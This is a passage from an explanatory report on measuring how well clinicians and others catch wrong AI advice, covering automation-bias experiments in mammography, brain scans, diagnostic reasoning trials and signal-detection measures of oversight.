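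*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, distinguished good advice from bad. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier study. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

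The cadets also scored about twice as high on the AI knowledge questions, but this may not explain their resistance to wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues analyzed cadet status together with an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, only cadet status predicted resistance. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, including military training and a professional interest in telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The public had also done the task three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI.

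The cadets rejected correct recommendations about as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of the trials compared with 45.1 per cent. A test that counted only how often people followed wrong advice would have made the cadets look like much better overseers than they were.

### Written examinations in medicine

Written tests can sometimes predict how people do their jobs. In Tamblyn and colleagues' study of Canadian doctors, scores on written decision problems predicted later complaints, while most scores from the practical examination did not.

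The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) includes long written tests of medical knowledge. In family medicine, the review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that scores predicted later written examinations but not supervisors' ratings of doctors in specialty training. A study of trainee paediatricians reached the conclusion in its title, *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted by the United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 2 Clinical Knowledge*.

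These results may be partly due to flaws in the supervisors' ratings, so they do not prove that written tests predict only other written tests. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that ratings of professionalism and communication were associated with what patients later reported about the doctors' behaviour. The relationship between supervisors' ratings and clinical outcomes is less clear, and a study in general surgery found no association with complications. A doctor's medical knowledge could therefore affect patients' health without being reflected in her supervisor's ratings.

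Patient deaths are a more serious outcome, but an imprecise measure of individual physicians. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributed 5 per cent of the variation in hospital patients' likelihood of dying to differences between physicians and 12 per cent to differences between hospitals. Even a perfect test of physicians could therefore explain only a small part of this variation. A small effect would still matter, because each physician treats many patients.

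Medical examinations have a better record than AI literacy tests, perhaps because they cover knowledge that doctors use in the decision itself, such as which drug is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. Knowing that natural language processing is a subfield of AI does not help anyone decide whether a particular output is wrong. Like the Canadian decision problems, a quiz for radiologists could concentrate on likely mistakes, such as which bleeds the tool tends to miss and what happens to its output when a patient moves during the scan. An examination in radiology might predict oversight better than one in AI, as chart-reading skill did in Jin and colleagues' study.

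### What a quiz can support

A quiz can show that someone lacks knowledge the job requires. Suppose the tool is unreliable on patients who have had brain surgery, because the company trained it on very few of their scans. A radiologist who doesn't know this has no reason to take extra care with those scans. The hospital could reasonably insist that she learn it before she uses the tool, and a quiz is the easiest way to check that she has.

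A wrong answer to such a question supports a firmer conclusion than a right one, because a radiologist who knows the answer may still forget to apply it at work. The hospital also has to keep the questions current. If the company retrains the tool on more surgical patients, a radiologist who has read the update could be marked wrong for giving the new answer.

Verí suggests setting a separate minimum for each requirement, so that a high knowledge score cannot make up for failing a practical task. In one example, a person supervising an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, lets it change files during a task that only requires reading them. That person should not pass, however well they did on the quiz. Verí presents these rules as a proposal that still needs testing, and found no validated test of individuals that covers all the skills needed to supervise agents.

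A quiz alone cannot support Kane's extrapolation step, the inference from a radiologist's answers to what they will do on an ordinary shift. To find out whether the quiz predicts oversight at all, the hospital could give the same radiologists the quiz and a set of scans with some wrong AI outputs, then see whether those with higher scores catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs.

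It would need more people than the Navy study had, partly because unreliable scores hide real relationships. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the quiz × reliability of the catch rate)*

If the quiz has a reliability of 0.80 and the catch rate has a reliability of 0.50 (the figure for nine faulty outputs in the earlier example), a true correlation of 0.5 between them would appear as about 0.32. The hospital would need about 76 radiologists to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Few hospitals have that many radiologists who read head scans, but several hospitals that use the same tool could run the study together.

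## Planted errors in a mammogram-reading experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with AI suggestions, some right and some wrong. Later experiments have built on their design.

For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal result to one that strongly suggests cancer. The category helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen showed a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, along with a heatmap that the radiologist could turn off. The AI was simulated, and the researchers controlled when its suggestions were wrong. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

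RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group, and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the radiologists' average experience with mammograms.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
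| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists correctly read between two and three of the 12 mammograms for which the tool gave a wrong suggestion, and the very experienced ones between five and six. When the suggestions were right, the two groups scored almost the same. A hospital that observed these radiologists only when the tool was right could not have distinguished five months of experience from 11 years.

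The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

### Why the design matters

The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, as months of reliable performance would in a hospital. If the first suggestion had been obviously wrong, they might have doubted all the others. The order of later suggestions matters too, because a failure tends to change how people use an automated aid more than a run of successes does. An examiner should therefore show every candidate the first error at the same point.

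Planting the errors let the researchers fit 12 of them into one short session. With a tool that is wrong once in 50 mammograms, each radiologist would have had to read about 600 mammograms to see 12 errors.

The 28 correct suggestions in the second set help identify anyone who rejected everything, and they also show that the radiologists were not simply copying. Each mammogram had only one correct category, so a radiologist who chose the wrong one after a correct suggestion had not followed it. All three groups did this about a fifth of the time.

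The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its errors. Planting errors is easy when the output is a category but harder when it is text. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials. The model refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the trick. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has written its draft.

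### What a simulated AI cannot show

The experiment cannot show how often AI tools mislead radiologists in practice. The simulated AI was wrong on 30 per cent of the second set, and people may behave differently when errors are rare, as in airport screening. Its errors may also differ from those of a real tool, which may occur mostly on images that people also find difficult.

It also cannot show whether the radiologists would have been better off without the tool, because they never read the mammograms unaided. Suppose the inexperienced group would have got 60 per cent right alone. On the figures in the table, the tool would help them on average unless it was wrong more than about a third of the time. If they would have got 75 per cent right alone, it would do harm once it was wrong more than about 8 per cent of the time. (Both calculations assume that people respond to each suggestion in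 the same way however often the tool fails.)

Real AI tools can help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems to be a fair assessment of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, which is more useful as a model for designing a test than as an estimate of the danger.

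### Three measures for one person

Dratsch and colleagues compared groups of radiologists. To test one radiologist, a hospital could show her 40 head scans, 12 of them with wrong AI outputs, and calculate three rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Does it need her unaided judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs she rejects or corrects ÷ all wrong outputs | Only to explain the result |
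| False override rate | Correct outputs she rejects or changes ÷ all correct outputs | Only to explain the result |
| Harmful switch rate | Correct first judgements she drops for wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements that met wrong advice | Yes |

The accuracy figures for wrongly advised mammograms can understate how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. If the right category is 2, the AI suggests 5 and the radiologist chooses 4, she has rejected the suggestion but is still wrong. An examiner should record separately whether the radiologist rejected the suggestion and whether she got the case right.

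The harmful switch rate distinguishes automation bias from inability. Suppose two radiologists each judge six of the 12 wrongly advised scans correctly, so both have a catch rate of 50 per cent. Without the tool, the first had judged those six and four others correctly. She abandoned four of those ten correct judgements, so her harmful switch rate is 40 per cent. The second judged the same six scans correctly with and without the tool, and no others, so her rate is zero. The first needs to learn to trust her own reading, while the second has to get better at reading scans.

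An examiner can get the candidate's unaided judgement in two ways. The first is to ask for it just before showing the AI's output. This is quick but may change how the candidate uses the advice, as happened in a trial on heart sounds. The second is to have the candidate read the same scans without the tool some weeks earlier. But people's readings vary from day to day, so some apparent switches will have nothing to do with the tool. The hospital could estimate how many by having the candidate read a few scans twice without it.

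AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, that used both methods. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then read them again at least a month later with a real AI tool. The researchers had moved 30 per cent of the tool's suggestions by one category, "enough to be plausible, not enough to be obviously wrong".

The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36 per cent) when they saw it before giving a judgement. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct judgement to follow it in 61 of 180 (34 per cent). The second figure probably understates the harmful switch rate, because the 180 appear to include readings in which the first judgement was already wrong.

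In a later session, the tool also showed heatmaps of the areas that had influenced its suggestion, and both figures fell by about half. But the radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time, which may explain some of the improvement.

A radiologist may also have a good reason to switch. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainees explained why they had changed an assessment after seeing the AI's output. They sometimes changed the category because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. Trust in the AI was the usual reason for changing only their confidence. An examiner should therefore count helpful switches as well as harmful ones, and could ask for a confidence rating before and after the advice.

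### Sensitivity and response bias

Two radiologists are hard to compare when one catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. That radiologist may be better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or just more willing to reject outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying the theory to oversight, with inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal.

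The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The overseer rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs. Sensitivity (*d′*) is then what *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calls the "distance between the means" of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. Response bias (*c*) is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between those means.

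If *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false override rate:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose two radiologists take the 40-scan test and catch the same number of errors:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
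| Correct outputs overridden | 3 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.67 + 1.24 = 1.92 (after rounding) | 0.67 − 0 = 0.67 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.28 | −0.34 |

Reader A is much better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Her positive response bias means that she leans towards accepting outputs, while Reader B leans towards rejecting them. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, to catch people who reject anything odd. (They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind.)

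The formulas fail if someone catches every error or none, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 12 out of 12 becomes 12.5 out of 13. A radiologist who caught all 12 errors and overrode three correct outputs would then have a sensitivity of about 2.94. The same correction would lower Reader A's sensitivity from 1.92 to 1.79, so a hospital should apply it to everyone or to no one.

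How suspicious the overseer should be depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. The best rule is to reject an output when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to arise from a wrong output as from a correct one, where:

*β = (share of correct outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error)*

If missing an error does 20 times as much harm as a false override, counting the lost benefit of the right decision in each case, the optimal *β* is about 0.12 in a test with 12 errors in 40 scans. For a tool that is wrong once in 50 scans, it is about 2.5. A radiologist who kept the ideal threshold for the test would reject far too many outputs at work. Her sensitivity is more likely to carry over than her response bias, though it could fall if she pays less attention when errors are rare.

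*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how far a radiologist's threshold for suspecting cancer can move. Radiologists read a set of old screening mammograms, half of which showed cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Without AI, they recognised 81 per cent of the cancers, while the original screening had found 61 per cent. They also raised more false alarms than the original readers.

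Six weeks later they read the set again with an AI tool that the researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening. They now recognised 75 per cent of the cancers, but correctly cleared 86 per cent of the healthy women, up from 67 per cent. With cancer as the signal, the formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.3 without AI and 1.8 with it, while response bias moved from −0.2 to 0.2. The radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts with AI, but they were also more reluctant to call anything cancer, so they missed 23 more cancers.

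Total accuracy rose from 74 to 80 per cent in that study, so accuracy alone would have concealed the extra missed cancers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that a threshold can shift even when accuracy stays the same. According to the paper, systems that help users examine hypotheses leave the threshold roughly where it would be without AI, unlike systems that recommend an answer.

Asking people for their threshold is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues surveyed 61 British heart specialists, who said they would need to be 65 to 69 per cent confident in their own diagnosis before disregarding an AI system that contradicted it. Those who had more confidence in AI gave higher thresholds. The questions were hypothetical, and the specialists might act differently with a real patient.

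### How little twelve errors can show

Reader A caught 9 of the 12 planted errors, or 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 per cent. In the long run, she may miss more than half of such errors, or almost none. If the pass mark were 70 per cent, her result would do little to show whether her true catch rate is above it.

Even the comparison between the two readers is uncertain. The large difference in their false overrides is unlikely to be due to chance, but sensitivity also depends on their catch rates, each estimated from only 12 planted errors. The difference in sensitivity is 1.24, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from −0.1 to 2.6, which just includes zero.

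To estimate a catch rate of about 75 per cent to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need around 72 planted errors, which means 240 scans if it kept the same proportion of errors. Reading them at half a minute each would take two hours. A test of this length is feasible for some kinds of image, but not for a task such as checking a long medical report.

Dratsch and colleagues' experiment has the same difficulty. It is good evidence that experience matters, but it gives almost no grounds for ranking people with similar experience. On mammograms where the AI's advice was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' scores had a standard deviation of 14.0 percentage points. If all 11 had been equally good and every case equally hard, chance alone would have produced about 11.5. In the other two groups, the scores varied less than this simple calculation predicts (11.6 points instead of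 12.5, and 9.1 instead of 14.4).

Researchers can easily mistake such variation for a trait. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists each diagnosed eight chest X-rays, two of which came with wrong advice. The advice came from human experts, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. They called radiologists "susceptible" if they misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, and 27.5 per cent did. Another 28.3 per cent diagnosed both correctly.

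Two cases each were not enough to identify which radiologists were easier to mislead. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled by each piece of wrong advice, about 25 per cent would be misled both times and 25 per cent neither time, so these two groups could appear by chance. Some radiologists may still have been easier to mislead than others.

The choice of errors also affects the result. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places doctors often overlook. If one candidate's planted errors are mostly in such places and another's are not, their catch rates are not comparable.

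### Automation bias or inability

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used errors that a real tool had made. Ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then interpreted the same 60 with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The tool had missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 mammograms of healthy women.

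| | Correct without AI (median) | Correct with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI wrongly marked | 21% | 39% |

With the tool, the readers did equally badly on the cancers it missed and the healthy women's mammograms it wrongly marked. They had recognised most of the missed cancers when they worked alone, so the lack of a mark probably did mislead them. But most of them had wrongly recalled the healthy women even without the tool, and they did so less often once it had marked the same mammograms, which were hard for people as well as for the AI. Without the baseline of how the readers did alone, a hospital might have blamed automation bias for both kinds of error.

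Surprisingly, the wrong marks made readers more accurate. One possible explanation is that the tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scored at 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain why they also missed more cancers.

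All the readers first read the mammograms without AI, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of seeing the mammograms again. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI and that the study used only one company's tool.

A study of brain scans makes the distinction between bias and inability especially clear. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. The AI wrongly marked some harmless vessel variations that look like aneurysms. Inexperienced readers judged the scans with these variations unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without AI, but in only 23 per cent with the false marks. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers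 and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers.

All three groups were therefore about equally able to recognise the harmless variations, but they differed in how well they held to that judgement when the AI contradicted it. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition, so the exact percentages are not reliable. But a hospital would need this design to decide whether a radiologist should practise reading scans or practise disagreeing with the tool.

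### Why a record of checking is not enough

An examiner might hope to avoid all this by recording what the overseer checks. A radiologist who looks at every part of a scan and opens the earlier scans seems not to be relying on the tool.

The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues tested something similar with people who supervised a simulated life support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and recommended what to do. The researchers recorded which readings people consulted before accepting the diagnosis. Between 20 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, depending on the study.

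Some of them had not checked all the relevant readings. Others had looked at information that contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, either because they discounted the information or because they didn't take it in. An examiner cannot use a log to distinguish this second group from people who checked properly, because a record that a radiologist opened last year's scan shows only that the scan was on her screen.

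Eye tracking is more precise, but not precise enough for a hospital to judge an individual radiologist. When readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment looked at cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Over a 30-second reading, the difference is about one point.

Test conditions also affect how thoroughly people check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A candidate with nothing else to do may check every output carefully. An examiner who wants to see her usual habits could have the phone ring from time to time.

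A radiologist can also check properly, reach the right conclusion and still follow an AI system's wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, trainees chose a BI-RADS category and then recommended what should happen to the patient. Some saw a wrong estimate of cancer risk from an AI system. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the correct category despite the wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. A test that recorded only the category would have counted them as having resisted the AI, although their patients would have received the wrong care. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, happened in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations.

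## Wrong advice given to physicians trained in AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, tested 44 doctors who had already completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Qazi's university, LUMS, says that a 20-hour course in the team's previous trial covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong.

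In the trial, which ran between June and August 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

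| | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If these averages cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies, they understate the effect of the errors, because both groups had the same advice on the three unaltered cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted difference in scores on the altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the difference among those who consulted it was about 40 points.

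If an AI tool marks every scan, a radiologist can't avoid its mistakes by choosing not to use the tool. A test of her oversight would have to show her the tool's output every time. Otherwise, the test would partly measure how often she consults the tool.

### What the rubric adds

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored the answers with a rubric. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial that used a similar form, because many studies of diagnosis measure only whether the answer is right, not how the doctor reached it.

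Suppose the AI suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia for a patient who has a blood clot in the lung. One doctor accepts pneumonia as most likely, but lists a clot second, notes that the patient has no fever and orders a scan that would reveal the clot. Another accepts pneumonia and orders only tests for infection. If examiners marked the final diagnosis as right or wrong, both doctors would score zero for it, although the first doctor's patient is much safer. With the rubric, the first doctor can receive a higher score than the second.

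However, it distinguishes less than one might expect. Under the registered scoring plan, reproduced on the trial website (Syfrah, 2025), the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earns 18 points and a reasonable one earns nine. Each plausible diagnosis on the list and each good next step earns one point. If each diagnosis also earns one point for the findings in its favour and one for the findings against it, a case is worth 30 points and the final choice makes up 60 per cent of the total. The more careful doctor could then get at most 12 points if the scorers rejected pneumonia outright.

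The rubric also can't separate a physician's reasoning from ChatGPT's. A physician who copies a correct list of diagnoses gets the same points as one who worked it out, so the score of 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice partly reflects ChatGPT's performance. An examiner could avoid this by also scoring an answer the physician gives before seeing the advice.

Blinding the scorers was sensible but may have been incomplete, because a scorer who saw the same unexpected diagnosis on several answer sheets could have guessed that it came from ChatGPT. Scorers also have to agree with one another, and in Goh and colleagues' trial they agreed only moderately well, with a weighted kappa of 0.66.

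### The missing unaided group

The registered plan measured automation bias by the gap in scores between the groups, with "greater score disparities indicating stronger automation bias". But the comparison group received correct advice, which raises scores, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. The trial cannot separate the two because no group worked without AI.

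In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted images before and after they saw an AI system's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. The difference between these changes is 18.2 points, but only about a quarter of it is harm from wrong feedback. That share would be larger among students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

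For the physicians in Pakistan, the unadjusted averages imply a score of about 62 per cent on the three altered cases, again assuming that the groups did equally well on the others. With unaltered advice the score was about 85. What this drop of 23 points means depends on how physicians would have done on the same cases with only their usual reference sources:

| Score without AI (hypothetical) | Harm from wrong advice | Help lost |
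|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 points | 5 points |
| 62% | None | 23 points |
| 50% | None (12 points better than without AI) | 35 points |

A recommendation with the wrong diagnosis at the top may still remind a doctor of other possibilities, which makes the last row less surprising.

Qazi's team had included an unaided group in its previous trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The 58 physicians who completed it had also trained in AI. Those with access to ChatGPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent and those without it scored 42.6 per cent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If physicians in the later trial had lost that benefit on three of their six cases, and the wrong advice had done no further harm, their average would have fallen by about 13.8 points, close to the observed difference of 14.0.

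That match is partly luck. The earlier scorers gave only two points for the best final diagnosis, according to the registration on Syfrah, while next steps could earn six, so the two sets of scores are on different scales. The earlier physicians also used ChatGPT directly instead of reading prepared recommendations. But the calculation shows that a gap this size could arise without automation bias.

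The gap could also come almost entirely from harm done by the wrong advice. American physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial scored a median of 76 per cent with a language model and 74 without, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. In the radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses were only 2.5 points more accurate than a control group without AI advice (95 per cent confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0). If the doctors in Pakistan had gained as little from good advice, losing it would explain very little of the gap.

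An unaided group would have settled this, and would also have shown whether trained doctors could identify the errors. The physicians who never consulted ChatGPT are a poor substitute because they chose not to use it, and they may have been more confident, more experienced or shorter of time than the others.

The errors might also have fallen on cases that were hard anyway, like some of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' experiment. On the questions that an AI model got wrong in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw the model's top two answers were right only 24.6 per cent of the time, but people without help did even worse, at 19.3 per cent.

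### What a certificate can prove

Everyone in the 2025 trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have followed more of the errors, or the same number. They might even have followed fewer, if 20 hours of working with ChatGPT made the trained physicians more comfortable with its answers. To find out, researchers would have to assign physicians to the course at random and then give wrong advice to both groups. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would not be enough, since physicians who sign up for such a course may already be more interested in AI, or more worried about it.

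The trial does support the narrower conclusion that completing the course did not guarantee resistance to wrong advice. All 44 physicians could have shown an employer the same certificate, yet those whose advice contained errors chose the right diagnosis less often. For an employer, this conclusion holds whether the cause was automation bias or the difficulty of the cases, because the patient is misdiagnosed either way.

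Some of the physicians may well have rejected all three errors, but an employer cannot identify them by the certificate, because everybody has one. If a hospital sends all 30 of its radiologists on a course and reports that all of them are competent to oversee the tool, it has not learned how they differ, which it needs to know to decide who will work alone at night.

A hospital can still reasonably require a course before anyone uses the tool. But a hospital that provides 20 hours of teaching per person can probably also test what the teaching achieved. The physicians diagnosed their six cases in 75 minutes, about a sixteenth of the time they had spent on the course. Six cases are far too few to judge an individual, but a test four times as long would still take only five hours.

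### A warning on the screen

Qazi's team began its next trial in January 2026, using ChatGPT-5.1. It tests a behavioural nudge, a change in what physicians see that steers them without restricting their choices. The registration, as Syfrah (2026) reproduces it, set a target of 50 physicians, again with at least ten hours of training in language models. Each physician diagnoses six cases, and this time both groups get wrong recommendations in three of them.

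One group sees the recommendations in the usual format. The other group's panel starts with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to set realistic expectations. Below that, a coloured signal shows the confidence level of an ensemble of AI answers for that case. Red means the confidence is below the model's usual accuracy, orange means it is at least that high but below 100 per cent, and green means all the answers agree. The green signal still comes with a caution. The registration was last updated in March 2026, when the team was still recruiting, and contains no results.

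This design is better than the earlier one for studying oversight, because both groups see the same mixture of right and wrong advice. But the main outcome is still an average score across cases, which can rise even if physicians get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose they reject 50 per cent of wrong recommendations and 20 per cent of correct ones, and the nudge makes them more suspicious of everything, raising those figures to 69 and 37 per cent. Their ability to tell the two apart has hardly changed. Yet in 100 recommendations, half of them wrong, they would catch about ten more errors and reject only about eight more correct answers, so they would appear to have improved. With a tool that is rarely wrong, most of the extra rejections would be of correct answers.

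Changes to an interface can easily raise people's scores without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 per cent of trials with the simplest version and 66.9 per cent with the richest. The score rose because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they had become better at recognising wrong advice. Across all four versions, they overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75 per cent.

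Even if the nudge improves physicians' sensitivity, the improvement might come from the signal rather than their own judgment. If red appears mostly on the cases with inserted errors, a physician can catch them by following the colours alone. This would still greatly benefit patients if the signal worked as well on the model's natural errors. But it could fail when the AI answers all give the same wrong diagnosis, since the signal would then be green. A hospital that uses such a signal should test its staff with the signal on, and include some wrong outputs marked green.

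### Practice with wrong advice

The course may have been the wrong kind of training. People might learn to catch errors by trying to spot them and being told which ones they missed. The registration for the 2025 trial required hands-on practice in evaluating the model's answers, but it did not require practice on planted errors or feedback on the ones the physicians missed.

The proposal has supporters in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians assess the patient before looking at the AI's output and take a "diagnostic time-out" when the output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. These suggestions are reasonable, but the review does not test them.

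The best direct evidence comes from a small experiment on industrial automation. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some trainees saw the system miss faults during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who saw the misses relied less on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses and made about as many commission errors as the others.

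With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in commission errors. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the trainees had practised with missing alarms but never with a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist who practises only on scans with unmarked bleeds may likewise learn to search the unmarked areas but keep accepting false highlights, so her course would need to include both kinds of error.

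*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But a course that halved the number of missed bleeds would be well worth having, even if it didn't eliminate the bias. The review also dates from 2010, long before anyone could train doctors on the mistakes of a language model.

Feedback matters because people are poor judges of whether an AI has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on the limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so the students seemed to notice that it had changed their minds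 but could not reliably tell whether their rankings had improved. Hayden and colleagues suggest that teachers discuss the case with students afterwards, but they did not test whether this reduces errors on the next case.

A convincing trial would randomly assign physicians either to practice with AI errors and feedback or to an ordinary course of the same length. Some weeks later, both groups would review new cases with a mixture of right and wrong AI advice, and a third group would review the same cases without AI. The researchers would have to count how often physicians rejected correct advice as well as how often they accepted wrong advice. The errors in the test would also have to differ from those in the course, because otherwise a radiologist could pass by remembering which scans the tool got wrong.

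## A heart-sound trial in which the AI got worse

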